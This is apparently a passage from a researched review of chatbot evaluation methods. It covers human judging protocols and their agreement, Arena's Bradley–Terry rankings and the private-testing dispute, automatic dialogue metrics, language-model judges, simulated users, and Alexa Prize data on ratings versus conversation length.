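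| Other version | Choosing between two replies at each turn | Comparing two whole conversations | Labelling one chatbot's replies | Rating one chatbot after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

(In the last two columns nobody compared the chatbots directly, so Smith and colleagues drew ratings of each at random and counted how often the main version's were higher. The two columns for single replies leave out the opening turns.)

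The model without dialogue training often gave replies that didn't fit the conversation. Smith and colleagues suggest that people noticed this more easily while chatting, especially with a better reply next to it, than when reading a finished transcript. The smaller model differed more subtly, and judges noticed the difference best when they rated a whole chat.

Smith and colleagues treat a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive protocol, which assumes that the main version really is better. That assumption is doubtful for reply length. Judges who saw both versions side by side strongly preferred the longer replies, while those who talked to one chatbot at a time only slightly preferred them. Seeing the replies together may have helped judges notice a real advantage, or it may have created a preference that ordinary users, who see only one reply, wouldn't have.

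Judges' opinions of the last few replies predicted their end-of-chat ratings better than their opinions of earlier replies did, so a chatbot that ends well may get too much credit. The end-of-chat ratings also varied more than the other measures when Smith and colleagues repeated the analysis on separate batches of data.

### How far judges agree

Researchers often report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

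α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures agreement between judges after accounting for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. In the Meena study, judges agreed 76% of the time about whether a reply was sensible, but alpha was only 0.42 because they called most replies sensible and would often have agreed by chance. They agreed 66% of the time about whether a reply was specific, with an alpha of 0.30.

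Finch and colleagues had a second judge assess 100 of their 400 conversations. Judges agreed more on most behaviour labels, such as whether a chatbot contradicted itself, than on most side-by-side comparisons or numerical scales, such as ratings of consistency.

Judges still often disagree, even though chatbots have improved. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of outsiders guessed which of two systems the user would find more satisfying, or answered "about the same". They gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, not far above chance. Judges don't always disagree this much, though. In *MP-Bench* (2026), three judges reached an alpha of 0.745 when they decided whether a voice assistant had behaved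 appropriately in a group discussion.

The reliability of a judgment also depends on which quality is being judged. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues collected 1,053 assessments of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Both parties were human, so the results may not apply to chatbots. Each outside judge rated 18 qualities from the point of view of the person seeking a film. Müller and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the conversations, and how much came from strict or lenient judges and from noise.

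Differences between conversations accounted for 30% of the variation in a single judge's satisfaction scores, and 69% when the scores of about five judges were averaged. For humanness the figures were 12% and 41%, and reaching 69% would take an estimated 16 judges. Müller and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which judges who thought well of a conversation tended to rate it highly on most qualities. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system again rose and fell together. A high correlation between judged quality and judged willingness to return may therefore reflect one overall impression, and is weak evidence of whether satisfied people do return.

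### What only the user knows

Averaging ratings from more judges removes noise, but it can't add information missing from the transcript. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, asked crowdworkers to rate their own open-domain chats with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, each about 20 messages long. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the 314 chats, imagining themselves as the user. In chats about emotional experiences, the outsiders' liking for the conversation correlated with the user's at 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 50. In chats about encyclopedia topics, the correlation was 0.35 for liking and 0.14 for engagingness.

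Noise explains part of this. Alpha among the outsiders was below 0.25 on every question. At an alpha of 0.25, the average of three judges would have a reliability of about 0.5, so its correlation with even a perfectly measured user opinion couldn't exceed about 0.7. The observed correlations are much lower, although the limit would also be lower if alpha was well under 0.25.

Two chats suggest what the outsiders missed. In one, the user mentioned a big move in two weeks, and the chatbot called it exciting and asked how they felt about it. The outsiders gave this conversation an average of 3.67 out of 5, but the user gave it 1. Another user gave the chatbot 2 for how well it matched their style, while the outsiders gave it 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that this user started formally and then shifted towards the chatbot's casual tone. The user may have felt that they were the one making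 the effort, even though the two speakers sounded alike to the outsiders.

Outsiders' judgments can still predict users' ratings when the questions are well chosen. In Finch and colleagues' study, 46 students held conversations of at least 30 turns with four chatbots and rated the quality of each. Outsiders' labels of the chatbots' behaviour generally predicted these ratings better than their scores on matching scales, and their side-by-side comparisons predicted them worst. The strongest predictors included errors of common sense and failures of empathy, relevance and consistency. How much knowledge the chatbot displayed, and whether that knowledge was correct, did little to predict the student's rating.

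Factual errors were nevertheless the best label for telling the chatbots apart. With 32 conversations per chatbot, this label separated all six pairs of chatbots at the 5% significance level, while an outsider's overall quality rating separated one pair. A measure can therefore distinguish chatbots very reliably by something users hardly notice.

Outside judges can reread a conversation, look up a claim, and catch a contradiction between the second message and the twentieth. They can therefore catch errors that users may miss, such as confident but false medical advice. Flattery is also less likely to sway their ratings, because the chatbot wasn't flattering them. But users know what they hoped to get from the conversation and how it felt, so their own ratings are better evidence of whether people enjoyed a chatbot.

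Detailed judgments take longer than overall ratings. Applying Finch and colleagues' final set of behaviour labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, while rating a whole conversation on eight scales took 2.8 minutes. They recommend the scales for measuring overall quality and the labels for finding particular faults. Their evidence comes from four chatbots that predate ChatGPT. Common-sense errors appeared in 15–20% of replies, and may have mattered more to users then than rarer errors would now.

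### How votes become a ranking

On public comparison sites, the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. The best known of these sites is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for both being bad.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score R and predicts that A beats B with probability

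P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of decisive votes, and a lead of 400 points to winning about 91%. The site can rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

The formula assumes that a single number describes each model's strength against every opponent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, probably because voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order, but a developer measuring how strongly voters prefer a new version to the old one would do better to use votes between the two.

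The scores are also purely relative, so a model can keep its place in a ranking while satisfying fewer people. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of votes on paired answers, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. The share of "both are bad" votes rose during the study. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, the paper attributes the remaining rise to voters' higher standards.

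### Length and style

The preference for longer replies in Smith and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons appears among volunteer voters too. Arena's main remedy, style control, adds the visible differences between two answers to the formula. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes another comparison site, uses the same method. It counts each answer's length, headings, list items and passages in bold, and fits

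log-odds that A wins = r_A − r_B + γ · (z_A − z_B)

where r is a model's strength, z holds the four style counts and γ holds the weight that voters give to each. If γ is positive for length, a longer answer gets extra votes beyond what the model's strength predicts, and the adjusted ranking discounts them. Arena's published weight for length in 2024 was 0.249. *RSI Arena* estimated 0.169 and 0.394 at two stages of its own voting, though the lower figure was compatible with no effect. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

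The adjustment can't fully separate style from substance. A long answer may win because it explains more, so discounting its length can also discount some of its merit. Warmth, humour and flattery aren't among the four counts, so any votes they attract remain in the score. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French comparison site Compar:IA, therefore warns against treating an adjusted score as a pure measure of skill.

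### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of favouring large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They examined about two million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. A company could see each private version's score and publish only the best. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole chatbots, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

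Singh and colleagues demonstrated the noise in the scores by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty.

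Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary and that the two entries' margins of error overlapped. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

The overlap shows that the two scores were consistent with equal ability, but it doesn't rebut the complaint about selection, because picking the highest score takes advantage of such chance differences. If a company tested 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of 21 points, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. Arena is right that fresh votes on the chosen model would remove this error, but they wouldn't remove an advantage from choosing the version whose style voters liked best.

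Meta's Llama 4 Maverick may be an example. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, it rose to second place on Arena in April 2025, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. The version on Arena may have been "optimized for conversationality" and so differed slightly from the public one.

Singh and colleagues also argued that access to Arena's data helps companies train models to suit its voters. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a set of Arena-like prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model, not human voters,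 had judged the responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's leaderboard rank would have improved.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a privately tested model keeps a "preliminary" score after release until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked, but it did not adopt their proposal to publish every private result. Developers may still test several versions, receive the scores privately and withdraw the versions that voters like less.

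## Automatic metrics tested against human judgement

Developers change a chatbot far more often than they can recruit people to judge it, so between human evaluations they score its replies with automatic metrics. Researchers test a metric by correlating its scores with human ones. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of scores put the items in the same order and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The items may be single replies, whole dialogues or chatbots, and the same metric can correlate well with human scores for one kind of item and poorly for another.

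### Replies, dialogues and chatbots

Higher-rated replies don't always make a higher-rated conversation. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had workers rate three replies from each of 124 conversations, and then the whole conversation, on scales from 1 to 5. The replies came from Google's Meena in some conversations and from a person playing the chatbot's part in others. Meena's replies averaged 4.19 and the people's 3.85, but Meena's conversations averaged 4.11 and the people's 4.60. A metric that predicted the reply ratings perfectly would have ranked Meena above people, the reverse of their ranking on whole conversations.

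Averaging over many replies removes random noise, but not a consistent error in favour of one chatbot. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that some metrics did poorly on single replies but much better at ranking chatbots. On one dataset, BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, had the highest correlation with human judgement for single replies but a poor one for chatbots.

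System-level correlations can also be high by luck, because most studies compare only a few chatbots. Mehri and Eskenazi's *USR* (2020) tested 17 metrics on PersonaChat, a set of chats between people playing assigned characters. Each metric ranked four "systems", one of which was a person. A simple count of shared words ranked all four correctly, for a correlation of 1.0, although its correlation with ratings of single replies was only about 0.13. A random ranking of four systems is correct one time in 24, so 17 random metrics would produce 0.7 perfect rankings on average.

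Chatbots are easier to tell apart with an automatic metric when some of them are plainly bad. *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) trained 1,750 systems to study how metrics behave. It found weaker correlations among the top systems, which developers most need to tell apart, than among all the systems.

### Word overlap

The oldest metrics compare a chatbot's reply with a reference, the reply that a person gave at the same point in a real conversation. Precision is the share of the chatbot's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the chatbot's reply, and

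F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a user asks the chatbot what it does for fun, and the reference is "I like to paint and swim". The reply "Mostly hiking and video games" shares only the word "and", so its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1/6 and its F1 is 0.18. The nonsense reply "i am you to do and your is like" shares four words, so its precision is 4/9, its recall is 4/6 and its F1 is 0.53.

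In *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) built a nonsensical reply from frequent words in the competition's training data. A bot that always gave this reply would have scored 19.6 out of 100 on F1, above the best entrant's 19.5.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the words and word sequences that a model's output shares with a reference text. A remark has many more good replies than a sentence has good translations. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. The reference reply turns the idea down, the model's reply accepts it, and the model scores zero because the two replies share no words.

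Liu and colleagues compared automatic metrics with ratings from 23 volunteers. They used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 technical ones about the Ubuntu operating system, each with five possible replies of varying quality. On Twitter, the best metric was BLEU-2, which counts matches of one and two words, and it correlated with the ratings at 0.36. On Ubuntu its correlation was 0.04, and no metric's correlation was distinguishable from zero. Disagreement among the volunteers can't explain these low correlations, since the average ratings from two halves of the group correlated at about 0.95.

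Metrics that compare the meanings of words did no better, correlating with human ratings at 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter. Yet these metrics had clearly separated simple models from advanced ones when Liu and colleagues first ran them, so a researcher who collected no human ratings would probably have concluded that the metrics worked.

### Perplexity and the ConvAI2 contest

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words of a real human reply. If the model gives the i-th of m words the probability p(wᵢ), then

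perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σ log p(wᵢ))

A model that gives every word a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Adiwardana and colleagues found that perplexity correlated strongly with their sensibleness and specificity score across versions of Meena. But perplexity doesn't measure how the model picks words when it writes its own reply, and researchers can't compute it for chatbots that select replies from a stored list.

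In 2018, the ConvAI2 organisers scored 23 entrants, whose chatbots were quite different, on perplexity, F1 and Hits@1 (how often a model picks the real reply from 20 candidates). Six of the leading teams then went on to human evaluation, in which crowdworkers held about 100 short chats with each chatbot and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4.

| Chatbot | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Human rating | Words per user message |
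|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17% | 17.8 | 3.11 | 11.9 |
| Hugging Face | 16.3 | 81% | 19.5 | 2.68 | 11.9 |
| Little Baby | – | 65% | – | 2.44 | 11.3 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.9 | 14% | 16.9 | 2.33 | 10.2 |
| Happy Minions | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 | 10.2 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 | 11.8 |

Hugging Face came first on every automatic metric, but Lost in Conversation won the contest. Crowdworkers ranked ADAPT Centre last, although it was second on the automatic leaderboard. The rank correlation between the leaderboard order and the human order was −0.31 for these six chatbots. Six are too few to show that chatbots with better metric scores tend to do worse with people, and the organisers had already used those metrics to remove the weakest entrants.

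Dinan and colleagues reread a sample of the chats without knowing which chatbot was which, and they also preferred Lost in Conversation. They noted that Hugging Face's model asked too many questions. It began a reply with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times in 100 conversations, while people did so 12 times. They offer this only as a tentative explanation, but it fits See and colleagues' finding that constant questions make a chatbot less engaging. None of the three metrics could detect this problem, because each scores one reply at a time, against a history written by two people.

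The human ratings could also miss repetition across conversations. Only 86% of the winner's replies were unique, compared with 97% of Hugging Face's. Crowdworkers would hardly notice this in a chat of four to six turns, but someone who used the chatbot every day might. The organisers had also invited volunteers to chat through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the bot five out of five. The organisers discarded the volunteers' results because so many of the conversations were senseless or offensive.

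### Scoring without a reference

Later metrics avoid the problem of multiple good replies by dropping the reference reply. Mehri and Eskenazi's USR uses RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words. USR hides each word of a reply in turn and uses the probability RoBERTa assigns to the hidden word to estimate how natural the reply is. A second version of RoBERTa, trained to tell the real next reply from a random one, estimates how well the reply fits the conversation. A regression fitted to human ratings combines the results into one score.

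USR's correlation with ratings of single replies was between 0.4 and 0.5 on two datasets, higher than that of any overlap metric. It was less reliable as a measure of interest, since its correlation with how interesting judges found a reply was about 0.46 on one dataset but below 0.04 on PersonaChat.

The same researchers' FED metric has the chatbot DialoGPT stand in for the user. A reply counts as interesting if DialoGPT would be likely to answer it with "Wow! Very interesting" and unlikely to answer with "That's really boring":

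score = Σ log P(positive follow-up) − Σ log P(negative follow-up)

FED's correlation with overall human ratings was 0.21 for single replies and 0.44 for whole dialogues. The correlation was higher for how interesting a reply was (0.41) than for whether the chatbot stayed consistent through a dialogue (0.12). Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the weak result for consistency to DialoGPT's training on Reddit, where people seldom point out that someone has contradicted themselves. They also warn that a developer could raise the score artificially by training a chatbot to elicit the right follow-ups.

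### Predicting engagement and disengagement

Ghazarian and colleagues wanted a metric for engagingness. The 0.85 correlation described earlier, between average reply scores and the score for the whole conversation, fell to 0.72 when they used only the best reply's score. Half of their 50 conversations were between two people and half were between a person and a bot, so some of the correlation may reflect the gap between people and the bots of 2017. In another dataset, *What is wrong with you?* (2022) found a correlation of no more than 0.48 between averaged labels of reply quality and ratings of the whole dialogue.

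Few datasets had engagement scores for single replies, so Ghazarian and colleagues gave each reply the score of its conversation. These scores correlated at 0.60 with scores that workers had given the replies directly. The researchers trained a classifier on the resulting 13,124 labelled examples to predict whether a reply was engaging, then tuned it on 300 more from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They compared its scores with human ratings of overall quality for other replies.

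| Replies tested | Relevance metric | Engagement classifier | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from a weak chatbot | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 300 written by people | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All 600 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The weak chatbot's replies were often off-topic, and judges apparently didn't care how engaging an irrelevant reply was. Nearly all the replies written by people were relevant, so engagingness did more to distinguish the good ones from the dull ones. Current chatbots seldom go off-topic, so the second row is the better guide to them.

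In *HERALD*, Liang, Liang and Yu (2021) wrote rules to detect four signs of disengagement in users' messages: complaining about the chatbot, disliking the topic, asking to stop or change the subject, and ending a message with something like "I don't know". They used the rules to label 5,644 turns from laboratory conversations with Gunrock, an Alexa Prize bot, and 18,306 turns from ConvAI2. Two of the researchers labelled a smaller set by hand.

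One of the rules Liang and colleagues used wrongly labelled "Oh I disagree. I think the movie was fantastic" as a sign of boredom because it contains the word "disagree". To find such errors, they estimated each example's Shapley value, which is the average change in accuracy on some of the hand-labelled data when that example is added to the training set. They then flipped the labels of examples that lowered accuracy and trained a classifier on the relabelled data.

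Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for engaged and disengaged messages, rose from about 78% with the rules alone to 86% on Gunrock, and from 77% to 86% on ConvAI2. Guessing would give 50%. Only 11% of the hand-labelled ConvAI2 messages showed disengagement, so if the classifier had the same error rate on both kinds of message, more than half of the ConvAI2 messages it flagged as disengaged would actually be engaged.

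The labels may also not reflect how users felt. On Gunrock, the rule for endings such as "I don't know" applied to 20% of messages, compared with 5% on ConvAI2. Liang and colleagues suggest that people speaking aloud have less time to think of an answer. Someone who hesitates for that reason may not be bored, and the researchers didn't test whether the flagged users were the ones who left.

### Language models as judges

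Since 2023, researchers have increasingly prompted large language models to rate or compare dialogues. *Testing the Testers* (2025) cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also cites evidence that model judges can choose whichever answer comes first in up to 75% of cases, favour longer answers regardless of quality, and favour their own answers by 10–25%. Showing each pair in both orders reduces the order bias. Training a judge on human ratings may not reduce the other biases, because the judge then learns the raters' biases, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

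The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12) set a harder test. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how students held 120 conversations of about 15 turns with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three other chatbots, then rated their own conversations on up to ten qualities. Entrants had to predict these ratings using open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers' baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a simple prompt, beat both teams with an average correlation of 0.17. This average treats negative correlations as positive; with their signs kept, it falls to 0.12.

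The baseline did better on the overall quality of the conversation, with a correlation of 0.38, but its correlation on empathy was only 0.06. Some of these figures may rest on few ratings. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting* (2025), by one of the competing teams, reports that fewer than a third of the dialogues in its data had an overall score. The Mistral chatbot scored relatively high on all the automatic metrics, but the students ranked it much lower. A developer who used these metrics to choose among the six chatbots might therefore have picked one that users liked less.

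Other tests have found much closer agreement. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports that language models' ratings and rankings both correlated very highly with people's. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores for emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues with those of three trained annotators. The weakest correlation, 0.34, was for ethical guidance. GPT-4o's scores showed no particular bias towards its own dialogues.

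Model size probably explains part of the difference, since DSTC12 excluded the large models that a company would probably use. The choice of human scores matters too. The annotators in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* were outsiders who read transcripts and followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, while the students in DSTC12 rated conversations they had taken part in. Numaya and colleagues' study showed that human outsiders also find it hard to predict participants' ratings, so a correlation of 0.38 from a small language model is not as poor as it looks. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that model judges matched people better on qualities that people agreed about, and people often disagree about engagingness.

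### Simulated users

A language model can also play the user, which lets developers test a chatbot in thousands of conversations overnight. Most checks of this method involve tasks rather than open-ended chat. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench's customer-service tests. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than people did. As a result, the systems under test succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

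Simulated users can make a system look better or worse than it is, so a developer can't correct for their errors by subtracting a constant. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks in *Lost in Simulation*. Simulated users overstated the system's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were least adequate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

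Simulation can still work for ranking systems on narrow tasks. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did for mathematics tutoring and document writing. But simulated conversations can look convincing individually and still differ from real ones as a group. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares the spread of behaviours across about 1,000 real conversations with that in simulated ones, and finds that simulated users miss some behaviours typical of particular domains.

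Engagement is especially difficult to simulate. People leave a casual chat because they are bored, dinner is ready or another app looks more interesting. Unless the designers of a simulated user have modelled these reasons with data from real users, the length of its conversations mostly reflects its instructions.

### Opinions or behaviour

The human scores in nearly all these tests are opinions, so a high correlation shows that a metric predicts opinions. The ConvAI2 organisers also recorded how much users wrote, which allows a small check against behaviour. Across the six chatbots in the table, the human rating and the length of users' messages correlate at about 0.35, or 0.86 without ADAPT Centre. ADAPT Centre's chatbot wrote the longest replies of the six, and Dinan and colleagues suspect that users copied the length of the messages they received. Since the organisers fixed the length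 of the chats, the data can't show which chatbot people would have talked to for longest.

Leong and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, raised a chatbot's engagingness score without any behavioural data. They had Llama-2-7B, a small language model, check whether its draft reply fitted the conversation, then rewrite it to be more engaging, and then rewrite it again to sound more natural. They scored the results with UniEval, an automatic evaluator that answers questions about a text. The engagingness score rose from 2.07 for the original replies to 2.45 for the rewritten ones. Without the engagingness step, it was 1.87.

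Leong and Lee also used UniEval to help choose the examples in the prompts. For the engagingness step, they picked the three dialogues with the biggest gap between UniEval's scores for an engaging reply and a dull one. The model was therefore imitating replies that UniEval already scored well, and some of the gain may reflect UniEval's scoring more than people's preferences.

Five human annotators also compared the replies. They preferred the rewritten replies in 59% of comparisons and the originals in 19%, so the rewriting made an improvement that people could see. The small model's rewritten replies also scored higher on engagingness than GPT-3.5's (2.45 against 2.39), but the annotators preferred the small model in 33% of comparisons and GPT-3.5 in 32%. This shows that a chatbot can score higher on engagingness without people preferring it, though it doesn't prove that the score was wrong,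 because the annotators were judging overall quality.

Nobody in the experiment was free to stop talking, so it could not show whether more engaging rewrites keep users in the conversation. Such rewrites might instead tire users by adding a lively question to every message, as Hugging Face's model may have done. A developer would have to compare reply rates and return visits in an A/B test to find out. Some researchers have predicted the star ratings of Alexa users, which at least replaces outsiders' opinions with users' own. Chai trained a model on whether users reply, which comes closer to measuring behaviour, but such a model still needs a live test. Meta's developers found that even a reward model built for their own product could be misleading.

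## User ratings and conversation length in the Alexa Prize

Amazon's Alexa Prize produced data that laboratory studies lack. Users could stop talking whenever they liked, and many then rated the bot, so researchers could compare ratings with conversation length.

### How the contest worked

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes the first contest, in which 15 bots went live in May 2017. Anyone who told an Alexa device "let's chat" heard a short introduction and then talked to one of the bots, which Amazon picked at random and did not name. Users could stop at any point, and Alexa then asked them for a rating from 1 to 5. The teams' long-term goal was a 20-minute conversation with an average rating of 4. At the end of the semifinals, the average rating was 2.87 and the median conversation lasted 1 minute 35 seconds.

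During the contest, the three finalists' average rating rose from 2.77 to 3.45, while their median conversation length grew by only 14%, to 1 minute 53 seconds. The 90th percentile of conversation length rose by 57%, to just over eight minutes. Such trends are hard to interpret because callers' expectations may change too. In the second contest, Amazon therefore sent some callers to the previous year's winner, with its content refreshed. All the new finalists received higher ratings than the old winner, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018).

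Alexa's question about speaking with the bot again measured users' intention to return, which they could rarely act on because their next request would probably reach a different bot. Researchers have still used the answers to measure satisfaction, as in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020). But someone who tried a bot out of curiosity and enjoyed the chat might honestly answer 2 because their curiosity is now satisfied.

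Conversations also ended differently in the finals. Three judges listened while someone else talked to the bot, and the conversation ended once two of them had pressed a stop button. The University of Washington's Sounding Board won in 2017 with an average rating of 3.17 and an average duration of 10 minutes 22 seconds. That duration reflects how long the judges were willing to listen, whereas the figures below come from ordinary users who decided for themselves when to stop talking.

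### Comparing the bots

Venkatesh and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of ratings from the first contest. The standard deviation was 1.5, which is high for a five-point scale. The largest possible standard deviation is 2, which occurs when half the users give 1 and half give 5.

Callers' average rating of their interest in talking to a bot again was 3.0 overall and 2.8 among frequent users, who had talked to the same bot at least twice. Users whom Amazon had recruited to judge engagement gave an average rating of only 2.4. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that people are more critical when they have to think about engagement specifically. The recruits still largely agreed with ordinary callers about which bots were better, since the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.93 across the bots.

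Across the bots, median conversation duration correlated with average rating at 0.81. With 15 bots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.93, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain. The share of incoherent replies correlated even more strongly with ratings, at −0.88. Much of the correlation between duration and rating may therefore come from the gap between incoherent bots and competent ones.

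Venkatesh and colleagues also tried to predict individual ratings from 60,000 conversations. Their best model used the words spoken, the duration, the number of turns and the bot's response time, among other features. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual ratings, so they accounted for about 12% of the variation.

Both figures can be right because averaging removes most of the differences between individual callers. If the bots' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, differences between bots account for only (0.3/1.5)² = 4% of the variation in individual ratings. Even predictions based on each bot's true average would correlate with individual ratings at just 0.2. The 0.81 describes only these small differences between bots, so it doesn't show whether, among callers to the same bot, those who stay longer like it more.

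### Conversations with the same bot

Three teams answered that question for their own bots. *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) analysed a month of conversations with the 2017 winner, and Fang's thesis, *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), examined the same data in more detail. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) studied Alana, another 2017 finalist. Walker and colleagues studied Athena, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2021. The last column of the table gives the correlation between actual ratings and the best model's predictions.

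| Bot | Rated conversations | Correlation of length with rating | Best prediction of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding Board | 68,453 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Alana | over 100,000 | 0.11 | – |
| Athena | about 32,000 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Conversation length accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in ratings in all three cases. Walker and colleagues had expected a strong correlation. The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain either the weakness of the correlation or its positive sign.

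Adding more information improves predictions of user ratings only up to a point. The thesis used thousands of features, including every common word, and Walker and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model. Both still left more than 85% of the variation in ratings unexplained, much like the model from the first contest. For Sounding Board, the callers' side of the conversation predicted ratings better than the bot's side (0.32 against 0.27), and combining the two did not improve the predictions.

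These figures come only from users who left a rating. Users rated 43% of Sounding Board's conversations of at least three turns, and about 20% of Athena's users left a rating. The correlation could be different among users who did not leave one.

### Turns that callers didn't want

Venkatesh and colleagues judged from a random sample that misunderstandings rarely lengthened conversations. In a later thesis, Fang examined misunderstandings and other unwanted turns more systematically by labelling the turns in 41,076 conversations with Sounding Board. Fang then correlated ratings with both the number of each kind of turn and its share of the conversation.

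| Kind of turn | Correlation of number with rating | Correlation of share with rating |
|---|---|---|
| Caller goes along with the bot | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Caller shows no interest in the content | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Caller rejects a topic | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Bot negotiates what to talk about | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Bot admits it didn't understand | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Longer conversations contain more turns of every kind, so even the number of rejected topics has a slightly positive correlation with ratings. Measuring bad turns as a share of the conversation removes this effect, and callers gave lower ratings when that share was higher. Total length doesn't capture this difference, because a turn that the caller merely put up with counts as much as one they enjoyed.

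Misunderstandings that the bot admitted were only weakly linked to ratings (−0.06), which partly supports Venkatesh and colleagues. But a bot can misunderstand without noticing. When one caller said the music in a film was good, Sounding Board offered to say something interesting about music. The log would not record this as a misunderstanding, so the figure may understate how much misunderstandings hurt ratings.

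Fang and colleagues also compared conversations of roughly equal length, between 36 and 50 turns. In those rated 5, the bot's software judged that the caller was engaged by 62.5% of the topics, compared with 28.6% in those rated 1 or 2. The number of engaging topics was almost the same, at 4.2 and 4.1, so callers who gave low ratings had apparently sat through more topics that didn't interest them.

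Some very long conversations were bad. Shalyminov and colleagues found people repeating themselves over and over, and removed the longest 5% of Alana's conversations before using the rest for training. A few users may also have stayed because they didn't know how to leave, since Sounding Board needed a routine for telling people to say "stop".

### Running out of things to say

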